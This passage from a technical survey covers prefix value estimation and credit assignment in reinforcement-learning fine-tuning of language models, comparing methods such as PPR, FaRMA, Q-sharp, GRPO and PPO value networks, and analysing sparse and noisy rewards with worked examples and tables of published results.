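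They ran both tests on paraphrasing, with pairs of questions from the website Quora and pairs of captions for the same image. The utility, BERT-iBLEU, rewards closeness in meaning to the source and penalises copying its words. One baseline trained only on human-written examples. Another, minimum risk training, is a variant of REINFORCE. The third, BRIO, ranks finished texts by utility and trains the policy to give the better ones higher probability. Each entry in the table gives the score with a beam of 1, then with a beam of 16:

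| Training | BART, questions | T5, questions | BART, captions | T5, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 67.92 → 68.64 | 52.16 → 45.57 | 76.40 → 75.32 | 74.93 → 71.22 |
| Minimum risk training | 73.64 → 77.59 | 67.57 → 65.06 | 77.10 → 76.20 | 72.13 → 71.70 |
| BRIO | 81.49 → 95.39 | 84.84 → 95.27 | 81.89 → 96.62 | 81.74 → 95.87 |
| PPR | 96.65 → 96.79 | 95.31 → 95.64 | 96.03 → 97.00 | 95.96 → 96.10 |

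(For BART on captions with a beam of 1, the paper's detailed results give PPR 96.93 instead of 96.03.)

Training on examples alone fails the monotonicity test. The T5 model for questions lost more than six points when beam search found texts with higher model probability. Minimum risk training fails in three of the four settings, all but BART on questions. BRIO improves with a larger beam but fails the resilience test, losing 10 to 15 points with a beam of 1, while PPR loses at most one.

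The weaker policies often generated candidates much better than the ones they ranked first. For BART trained on question examples, the best of the 16 candidates averaged 88.61, twenty points above the top-ranked one. The best completion makes sense as a training target when, as here, the policy can generate good completions but gives them too little probability.

A policy can pass both tests without valuing prefixes correctly. One that always writes the same text for a given source would pass whether that text was good or bad, and the margin of 0.5 pushes a policy towards that kind of certainty. PPR's high scores are evidence that its text is good only to the extent that the utility is reliable, and on that utility its paraphrases of questions scored far above the human references, which scored 79.28. When annotators compared outputs from a beam of 16, they preferred PPR to BRIO in 24% of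 cases and BRIO to PPR in 18%, with the rest comparable. They preferred PPR to training on examples alone in 58% of cases, and the reverse in 12%.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective, in single runs with T5 and a beam of 16. On captions, training only on the policy's best candidate scored 91.24, compared with 71.22 for only the human examples and 96.21 for only the pairwise loss. On questions the scores were 77.41, 45.57 and 82.48, and all three parts together reached 95.64. Imitating the best sampled text can therefore produce much of the gain without any prefix values, though on questions the benefit vanished when human examples were added without the pairwise loss. The experiments support training on choices at branching points, but they do not compare the best completion with the average, because no run replaced the highest utility below a node with the mean.

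The models were small, with 60 million parameters for T5 and 139 million for BART, and generated single sentences. In one analysis, the most common output length was 10 tokens. On translation with required words, where sentences had fewer than 32 tokens, PPR led BRIO by 1.55 points with either beam setting. Lee and colleagues leave longer texts to future work. A tree of 32 candidates would cover very few of the choices in a 500-token solution, and many nodes would have only one finished text below them, making the maximum and the mean equal.

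### Preference labels passed down to prefixes

PPR needs a utility that can score every candidate, but human preference data contain only pairs of finished texts with the better one marked. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained on such pairs may give an unfinished text any score, because the training loss doesn't restrict it. Their solution, PARGS, also applies the label to prefixes, so each prefix of the preferred text counts as better than the prefix of the same length from the other text.

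With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the difference between the scores PARGS learns for two prefixes gives the probability, in the dataset, that a text starting with the first prefix beats a text starting with the second. This too is a kind of average, over the completions in the dataset instead of those the policy would write.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give a counterexample that fits the court summary well. Suppose the dataset contains one summary with continuation A and three with B, of which one is excellent and two are garbled. Annotators have made three comparisons. The excellent B beat A, and A beat each of the garbled ones. The prefix that ends in B has won one comparison in three, so the learned scores satisfy

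$$\sigma\big(V(\text{B}) - V(\text{A})\big) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. B's score ends up 0.69 below A's, although the best summary of all begins with B. The result also depends on which pairs the annotators happened to see. If two more of them had compared the excellent B with A and agreed, B would have won three comparisons out of five and ranked higher.

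Rashid and colleagues make the same objection to the average, which Mudgal and colleagues use in controlled decoding. They give an example in which the base model completes one prefix with a text worth 6 or a text worth −6, equally often, and always completes another with a text worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the prefix of the best text gets the lower value, which they regard as suboptimal. But if the base model writes the rest unaided, the two prefixes will score 0 and 4 on average. The example therefore proves that the two definitions of value disagree, but not that the average is wrong.

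Their own method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), scores a prefix by its best completion. Checking every possible completion is out of the question, so they impose a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \max_{a} V(x, y_{\le t}a).$$

If this holds at every step, a prefix has the same value as its best next token, and so on to the end of the text. The condition is a version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Training a model to meet it is temporal-difference learning with the maximum over next tokens in place of the policy's weighted average. For the opening of the court summary, this raises the target from 0.54 to 0.9.

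FaRMA alternates between training on pairs of finished texts, where it learns to score the preferred one higher, and training on prefixes from the preferred texts, where it minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. Its network scores all possible next tokens in one pass, whereas an ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for each token to find the maximum. The single pass also makes FaRMA fast at generation time.

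Rashid and colleagues prove that every prefix of an optimal text scores at least as high as any other prefix. The proof assumes that training data is infinite, that the model is sufficiently expressive and that the condition holds exactly. Real training falls far short of these assumptions. The maximum runs over the whole vocabulary, but the prefixes come only from preferred texts, so it includes many tokens that never follow those prefixes in the data. If one of these tokens has an inflated score, the maximum selects it and passes the error back to earlier prefixes. Bahdanau and colleagues' critic had a similar weakness with rare words.

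The guarantee also permits ties between prefixes, which are probably common near the start of a text. A summary that opens with a false claim can correct it in the next sentence, so its best completion may be nearly as good as that of an accurate opening, but a policy that seldom corrects itself is unlikely to write that completion.

On the TL;DR summarisation data, Rashid and colleagues used each method to guide a one-billion-parameter Llama model and scored 100 summaries with a separate reward model. PPO, which trains the language model itself, is included for comparison:

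| Method | Mean reward ± standard error | Generation time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guidance | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding (average completion) | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 |
| ARGS (whole-text reward model applied to prefixes) | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 |
| PARGS (inherited labels) | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 |
| FaRMA (best completion) | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 |

FaRMA leads controlled decoding by 0.90, about four standard errors of the difference if the samples are independent, and PARGS by 0.49, about two standard errors. On 50 dialogue prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 ± 0.18, controlled decoding 1.24 ± 0.13 and PARGS 1.63 ± 0.17, so FaRMA's lead over PARGS on these prompts could easily be chance.

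FaRMA's gain in speed is better supported than its gain in reward. CARDS, which calls the language model more often to reach a chosen reward threshold, scored 1.73 ± 0.16 on TL;DR in the main comparison. With a higher threshold it reached 2.60 ± 0.19, well above FaRMA, but took 78 minutes. FaRMA also differs from controlled decoding in its network, training data and loss. Rashid and colleagues did not include a FaRMA network trained with averages, which would have isolated the effect of the maximum.

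### The base model's part in the value

Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the base model at all. The method is meant to improve the base model, so they see no sense in judging a prefix by how that model would complete it.

Valuing a prefix by its best completion can steer FaRMA towards the worse choice, because the base model still strongly influences how the text continues. During generation, FaRMA multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the exponential of the token's value times a guidance weight. In the court summary, a weight of 1 raises the chance of finishing B well from 0.30 to 0.44, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.59. B is the better choice only when this chance is above 0.50. With a weight of 1, the best-completion value steers the text towards B, which then averages 0.56, less than the 0.60 available from A.

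The usual objective for training on human preferences also includes the base model. It is the expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(y;x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of the difference. Under the policy that maximises this objective, the value of a prefix, with the remaining penalty deducted, is

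$$V_\beta(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(u(y;x)/\beta)\big].$$

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, point out that this formula connects the two definitions. $V_\beta$ approaches the base model's average score as $\beta$ grows, and the best completion's score as $\beta$ approaches zero. For continuation B, it is 0.52 at $\beta = 1$, 0.60 at $\beta = 0.35$ and 0.78 at $\beta = 0.1$. Continuation A stays at 0.60, so B is preferred once $\beta$ falls below about 0.35.

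The base model appears in the formula for every positive $\beta$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this to estimate the value of a prompt by sampling several texts from the base model. Even in the limit of zero penalty, the value still depends somewhat on the base model, because the maximum covers only tokens to which the base model gives nonzero probability, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes. A value that doesn't depend on the base model suits a system that can find the best text anywhere without penalty, but the objective behind preference training does not describe such a system.

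Rashid and colleagues are nevertheless right that the base model's plain average can be a poor guide. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small tree. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.05. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, guidance by the average always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy goes right and picks the path that earns 1. The average fails here because it measures what the base model would earn if it wrote the rest without guidance, but the guidance continues to the end.

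Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, learns the distribution of the base model's final rewards and computes $V_\beta$ from it. They compared it with guidance by the average on two sets of mathematics problems, using two Llama models with eight billion parameters each:

| Problems and base model | Base accuracy (%) | Guided by the average: accuracy (%), KL | Guided by Q♯: accuracy (%), KL |
|---|---|---|---|
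| GSM8K (school arithmetic), Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8, 6.39 | 78.4, 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5, 7.43 | 85.1, 3.67 |
| MATH (competition problems), Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9, 15.27 | 27.1, 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3, 26.8 | 46.7, 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate by 0.6 to 2.2 points and moved less than half as far from the base model. Part of the accuracy gain may come from its different loss and from collecting new data with the guided model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on held-out problems, changing the loss alone added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH.

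The difference in KL is easier to explain. Because the answers are either right or wrong, the average and $V_\beta$ both rise with the chance of success and rank all prefixes in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they favour one prefix over another. Suppose a token raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 50%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Zhou and colleagues normally used, guidance by $V_\beta$ multiplies that token's relative probability by about 10, in line with the tenfold rise in the chance of a right answer. Guidance by the average multiplies it by $e^{0.45/0.1}$, or about 90.

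## Scores that rarely tell texts apart

We assume for now that the utility equals true quality. It can still give the same score to nearly every text the policy samples. Value estimates based on those scores are then rough, and the policy learns little from them.

### How many rollouts a value needs

Suppose a verifier marks solutions to a mathematics problem 0 or 1, and the policy succeeds from a certain prefix 5% of the time. If the prefix's value is estimated from eight rollouts, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$, and the estimate is zero, the same as for a prefix with a fatal mistake. With probability 0.28, exactly one rollout succeeds and the estimate is 0.125, two and a half times the true value. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 59 rollouts.

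Comparing two prefixes usually takes more. If one rollout's score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two means of $K$ rollouts each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. For a true difference $\Delta$ to equal 1.96 standard errors,

$$K = 2\sigma^2\left(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, $\sigma^2$ is 0.2475 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, which gives about 190 rollouts per prefix. With that many, the worse prefix has the higher observed success rate about one time in forty. With eight rollouts each, it has the higher rate 26% of the time, and the two tie another 18% of the time.

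Graded scores can require far fewer rollouts. If the scores of summaries completed from each prefix have a standard deviation of 0.1, eight rollouts per prefix are enough to distinguish averages 0.1 apart. The court summary requires an intermediate number. Continuation A always scores 0.6, while B's scores average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so it takes about 20 rollouts of B to show that its average is clearly below A's score.

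A small sample can also miss the best completion. Four rollouts from B all miss the good ending with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$. The best score in the sample is then 0.3 instead of 0.9, so A appears better even when the two are compared by their best completions, which should favour B. With an exact utility, this error always makes the value too low, and it is worst for rare endings. If the policy writes an excellent ending 1% of the time, eight rollouts miss it in 92% of cases.

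### Groups with equal scores

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers whose scores are all equal. For a group of eight and a success rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$:

| Success rate | Chance that all eight scores are equal | Answers sampled per useful group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 104 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 8 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 24 |

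Problems that the policy nearly always solves are as uninformative as those it nearly always fails.

A common remedy is to filter out groups in which every answer has the same reward, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe. The last column of the table gives the extra sampling needed to replace these groups, which is greatest for the problems where the policy has most to learn. Filtering also makes hard problems look easier than they are. At a true success rate of 5%, the remaining groups have an average success rate of 15%, so the baseline that GRPO subtracts is about three times the true rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a related finding that group-relative credit is systematically too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones.

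In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to produce more successful attempts by having the model correct its own mistakes. They use half of the sampling budget for ordinary attempts. The model then diagnoses each attempt, identifies the turn where it first went wrong, and restarts from that turn with its own advice in the prompt. The training copy omits the advice so that the policy learns to make the correction without it. The part before the restart gets no gradient because it is the same in both attempts. Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on agent tasks and mathematics.

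However, the corrected attempts come from a model that was given advice, and the policy might seldom write them without it. This mismatch can destabilise training, so Shi and colleagues triple the credit for successful attempts. The method also depends on the model's ability to find its own mistakes.

### Small differences and small gradients

Sampling more texts cannot help much if the policy's texts really do score almost alike. A policy gradient weights each text by its utility minus the average. When these differences are small, the update is small even if the program could compute it exactly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on its size for a prompt $x$:

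$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected utility, $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the utility over the policy's texts. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average score doesn't appear in the bound, so a policy can be stuck at a low score as easily as at a high one. Optimisers that rescale the gradient of a whole batch don't solve the problem, because prompts with small gradients still contribute little compared with other prompts in the batch.

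Razin, Zhou and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, a considerable number of prompts had outputs with low and nearly identical scores. One was NarrativeQA, where the pretrained model often continued the passage it was given instead of answering the question about it. The CNN/Daily Mail summarization dataset was not among the three.

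On NarrativeQA, the less a prompt's scores varied before training, the less reinforcement learning changed its average score. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for training on human-written answers. Poor sampling could also explain this, so the same paper tested classification tasks small enough to check every possible answer and compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high rewards in a reasonable time on inputs whose scores barely varied at the start.

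People usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of texts that they rank correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A model can rank three summaries perfectly while scoring them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise expected quality by a fixed amount. The bound grows as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times larger. They also proved that, for a simplified policy in which every text has its own adjustable probability, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

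Their experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters support this. Surprisingly, training on a reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, if the reward model's scores for the policy's texts were more spread out. Comparing variances requires a common scale, since multiplying all scores by ten raises the variance a hundredfold without adding information. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

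One remedy is to replace pass-or-fail marks with graded ones. Suppose the policy chooses A and B equally often in the court summary, and a judge passes only summaries that score 0.8 or more. Only the good version of B passes, and it makes up 15% of the summaries, so in 27% of groups of eight, every summary fails. With the graded scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, all eight summaries score the same in only 0.4% of groups. But grading also changes what the policy learns. B is the better continuation under pass or fail, with a value of 0.3 against zero for A, but A has the higher average graded score, so training may settle for the safe, dull summary. Graded scores can still be sparse if all of the policy's texts fall on the same part of the scale.

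Training first on human-written examples changes which texts the policy samples. This training doesn't use the utility, so its gradient doesn't depend on the spread of the scores. In a simplified linear model analyzed by Razin, Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, while training on examples needs time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, these bounds are 10,000 and about 5, ignoring constant factors.

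On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a test reward of 0.116 on its own and 0.544 after training on examples. Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for varied choices by the policy did not increase the training reward. Random variety rarely helps when only a tiny fraction of the possible texts are good.

Demonstrations cost money because people have to write them, but a policy may need only a few. With 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual training steps, later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after full training on the examples. These tests used models that are small by current standards (GPT-2 and T5-base). A small set of examples also gives the policy a start only on the kinds of good text in that set.

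### Credit over long distances

A value network should help with sparse rewards by carrying information from the final score back to earlier tokens. PPO's parameter $\lambda$ controls how directly it does this. If a common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ is also used to compute the network's training targets, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with weight $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The other 99.4% of the target comes from the network's own predictions for the tokens in between. At 500 steps, the final reward's weight is below one in a hundred billion. Nothing is lost if the predictions are accurate, but they are inaccurate early in training.

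Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a failure of PPO on long mathematical reasoning to this decay and to how the value network was initialised. Developers often initialise the value network from a reward model, which tends to give lower scores to earlier, less complete prefixes. The predicted value therefore rises as the text gets longer, whatever its content, and every step looks like an improvement. The earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit because their credit includes the false gains from later steps. In the experiments, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

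Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They first trained the value network on outputs from a fixed policy, by regression on the final rewards ($\lambda = 1$). During reinforcement learning they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the value network but used a lower setting for the policy. A 32-billion-parameter model with a context of 8,000 tokens then took the AIME, a hard mathematics competition:

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
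|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained value network | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained value network and separate $\lambda$ | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

The warm start requires a round of sampling and scoring before the policy learns anything, and its length needs tuning. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

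The best $\lambda$ for the policy is less clear. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against setting it below 1, because errors in the predictions can then bias the policy gradient, whereas at 1 they only make it noisier. Yuan and colleagues measured 41.9% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99, 41.3% with 0.95 and 29.4% with 1, but Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found 1 best in *VinePPO*. Length may explain some of the disagreement, because the *VinePPO* solutions had at most 1,024 tokens, and a longer text leaves more room for chance after any given token.

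### How accurate value networks are

Rollouts make it possible to check a value network directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO on the MATH competition problems. They sampled 256 rollouts from each reasoning step to get a near-exact value, and counted the network's prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of that value. The network's accuracy began low and rose to 65% during training. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the network with the mean of nine rollouts per step, and its accuracy stayed between 70% and 90%.

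The high figure for rollouts depends on which steps the test contains. When the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates nine rollouts can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Most of the correct estimates must therefore come from steps where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The 256-rollout reference itself has a standard error of 0.03 at a value of 0.5, so a perfect prediction would sometimes count as wrong.

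A second test provides stronger evidence. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Rollouts identified the best step far more reliably.

The network had seemed well trained by the usual measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in final rewards across tasks. A network can score well on that measure by learning which problems are hard and which solutions look hopeless, even if it cannot detect the effect of the next sentence. The trained network's errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that openings resemble the training data and later steps vary more, so memorising works only near the start.

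In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer four-billion-parameter model. Values estimated from repeated rollouts often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the value network's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. During training, its predictions became better at separating successful solutions from failed ones but varied less within each solution.

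Part of their explanation starts from the labels. With $\lambda = 1$, every prefix of a text has the same label, the utility $u$ of the finished text. The squared error, averaged over the text, is then

$$(u - \bar v)^2 + s^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the network's predictions along the text and $s^2$ is their variance. The second term penalises any variation within the text.

Suppose the first half of a solution has a value of 0.5, and the second half takes it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If a solution drops to 0.1 and fails, its label is 0 throughout, so the correct predictions of 0.5 and then 0.1 have a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a flat 0.3. Over all solutions, the correct predictions still have a lower error than a constant 0.5 (0.17 against 0.25), because nobody can tell from the first half how the second will go. The penalty therefore doesn't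 change what a flexible network would learn from unlimited data, but it can affect a real network trained on a limited number of texts.

Li, Yan and colleagues also blame the similarity of neighbouring prefixes, which differ by one token and push the network's weights in nearly the same direction. They therefore train the value network on only three widely spaced prefixes per text. This cut the squared error, measured against values from repeated rollouts, by 36% when 30% of the way through a solution, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The method needs no extra rollouts, and they report better policies in models with four and eight billion parameters.

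A larger value network does not seem to help much. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed model, so that a changing policy would not complicate the results. They used ten random seeds for each size. The average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply from seed to seed.

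Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network may not allow enough computation to predict how a long solution will end. They instead use a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a value from 0 to 10. This model was more accurate, improved more with size and varied less between seeds, but it must generate text for every value. It also needs information about the policy that wrote the solution, so its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. Even GPT-5 predicted values poorly without enough information about the policy.

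A poor value network can be worse than none. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that adding one lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 90.3% to 80.7%. The language model was a diffusion model, which fills in many tokens at a time. The text therefore changes abruptly, which may make its value especially hard to learn. *LightningRL* suggests that the value network's errors were sometimes larger than the real differences in value and reversed the sign of some credits, which would penalize good steps.

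All of these tests used tasks with right or wrong answers. A value network may be easier to train on summaries with graded scores, since each final score carries more information than a pass or a fail, but the differences between one sentence and the next may also be smaller.

### Where to spend the rollouts

Rollouts are more accurate than these networks but generate many more tokens. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO with the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a one-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 and 3 times faster, respectively, because it needed far fewer rounds. Accuracy also rose as the number of rollouts increased from one to three to nine. Solutions of 1,024 tokens favour this method, because the number of tokens it must generate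 grows with the length of the text. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) criticises the method for using so many tokens to estimate each credit.

Most of that effort goes to steps that matter little, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. Splitting 400 rollouts across 50 steps gives eight per step, too few to reliably separate a success rate of 0.55 from one of 0.45. Giving 200 to each of two continuations at one important branching point is enough, but this requires knowing in advance where that point is and leaves the remaining steps with no credit of their own. A value network could locate the point with little compute, but a network with flat predictions misses the steps where the value jumps.

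## Scores with random errors

A judge model that reads the same court summary twice may score it 0.55 and then 0.68. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The harm they do depends on how the estimator combines the scores.

### Averages, maxima, differences and rankings

Averaging shrinks the error. The mean of $K$ errors has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.05 for four rollouts and 0.025 for sixteen. The completions also differ in quality, which adds to the scatter. If their true utilities have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have variance $s^2$, the variance of the estimated value is

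$$\frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{K}.$$

With exact scores, one rollout was enough to show that continuation A of the court summary is worth 0.6, and about 20 rollouts of B were enough to show that its average is lower. With the random error, showing that B's average is lower than A's takes about 26 rollouts of each.

The program could also score each completion several times. This helps little with B, because its completions differ in quality far more than repeated scores of the same completion differ from each other. Scoring each completion four times lowers the variance by 9%, while doubling the number of completions halves it. All completions of A are equally good, so scoring one completion four times lowers the variance as much as scoring four completions once each.

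Taking the maximum of several scores turns random error into an upward bias, because the highest score usually belongs to a text with a positive error. If every completion has a true utility of 0.6 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of two scores averages 0.66, the highest of four 0.70 and the highest of eight 0.74. A branch with eight completions therefore has a higher maximum than an equally good branch with two 80% of the time. Even if the larger branch's true utility is only 0.55, its highest score averages 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the smaller branch.

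PPR is susceptible to this bias because it values each node of its tree by the highest utility below it. Beam search tends to return more candidates from branches that the policy already prefers. When the utility is noisy, those branches get higher values just because they have more candidates, and training then makes them even more likely.

With exact scores, the highest score among a few rollouts was too low on average, but random errors raise it. For continuation B, whose best completion is worth 0.9, the highest of eight scores averages 0.87 when the scores are exact and 0.93 when they are noisy. More rollouts reduce the risk of missing the good ending but increase the upward bias from random errors. Choosing the best completion by one score and estimating its value with a new score removes this bias but requires extra scoring.

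Reward shaping uses the difference between neighbouring values. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference is twice that of either value, so two values with errors of 0.05 give a reward with an error of 0.07. An error of that size hardly matters for the false sentence in the council summary, which lowers the value by 0.3. But a sentence that truly raises the value by 0.02 would get a negative reward 39% of the time.

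Errors in the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed over a whole text. An overestimate after the second sentence raises that sentence's reward and lowers the third sentence's reward by the same amount, so it moves credit between neighbours without changing the total. Neighbouring values may also share part of their error, for example when one network predicts both, and the shared part cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the errors is above one half, the difference is less noisy than either value.

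Rankings go wrong most often when two texts are close in quality. With a true gap of $\Delta$, the chance that the worse text gets the higher score is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With errors of 0.1, the order is wrong in 2% of pairs for a gap of 0.3, in 24% for a gap of 0.1 and in 47% for a gap of 0.01. PPR's loss ignores the size of the gap, so pairs whose order is almost a coin toss affect the policy as much as clear ones. Averaging four scores per text cuts the 24% to 8%.

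### Pass-or-fail marks

With a pass-or-fail verifier, random errors are flipped marks. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that fail. If the policy's completions of a prefix are right with probability $V$, the share that passes is

$$V_{\text{obs}} = (1-\rho^-)\,V + \rho^+(1-V) = \rho^+ + J\,V, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

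Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. If $J$ is positive, better prefixes still have higher observed values, but the gaps between them shrink to $J$ times their true size. A negative $J$ reverses the order. Because $\rho^+$ is the same for all prefixes, it cancels when their values are subtracted, so a shaping reward computed from observed values is, on average, $J$ times the correct one.

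With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, $J$ is 0.7. Prefixes with true success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 then have observed rates of 0.485 and 0.415. Because the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, detecting it takes about 390 rollouts per prefix, compared with 190 when the marks are exact. The required number of rollouts grows roughly as $1/J^2$. If the verifier flips 40% of all marks, $J$ is 0.2 and detecting the gap takes about 4,800 rollouts per prefix.

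False positives are most harmful when success is rare. At a true success rate of 5%, a verifier with these error rates passes 13.5% of completions, and 70% of those are wrong. The hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout passes, is even less reliable. With eight rollouts, a prefix that cannot lead to a correct answer gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-0.9^8 = 0.57$, compared with 0.69 for a prefix with a 5% chance of success, so the label barely distinguishes them.

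False positives also affect groups in which all eight answers are wrong. With exact marks, GRPO learns nothing from these groups. At a false-positive rate of 0.1, at least one answer passes in 57% of them, and GRPO makes a randomly chosen wrong answer more likely. On average, these updates do not favor any wrong answer over the others, but they add noise to training.

### How noisy ratings and judges are

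Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far people agree with themselves and with each other about translations. Sixteen students rated translations from German to English on a five-point scale, and another 14 chose between pairs of translations. Some items appeared twice. The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level:

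| Task | Same rater, second rating | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Choice between two translations | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The difference between 0.40 and 0.51 was not statistically significant. Alpha is roughly the share of the ratings' variance that comes from the translations, so at 0.40 a rater's inconsistency contributes 1.5 times as much variance as differences in translation quality. The mean of $m$ ratings has an alpha of about $m\alpha/(1+(m-1)\alpha)$. Reaching 0.8 would take the average of six ratings by the same person, if each were a fresh judgement, or of 14 ratings by different people.

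Part of the disagreement was systematic, because some raters were consistently stricter than others. When Kreutzer and colleagues put each rater's scores on a common scale, alpha between raters on the five-point task rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) fitted a noise model to crowd workers' individual ratings of 7,200 sentences on a scale up to 100. Ratings varied little for very good and very bad translations, but for a translation with an average rating of 50, the standard deviation was about 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about three times the error of 0.1 assumed above, and about ten ratings would have to be averaged to reduce the error to 0.1.

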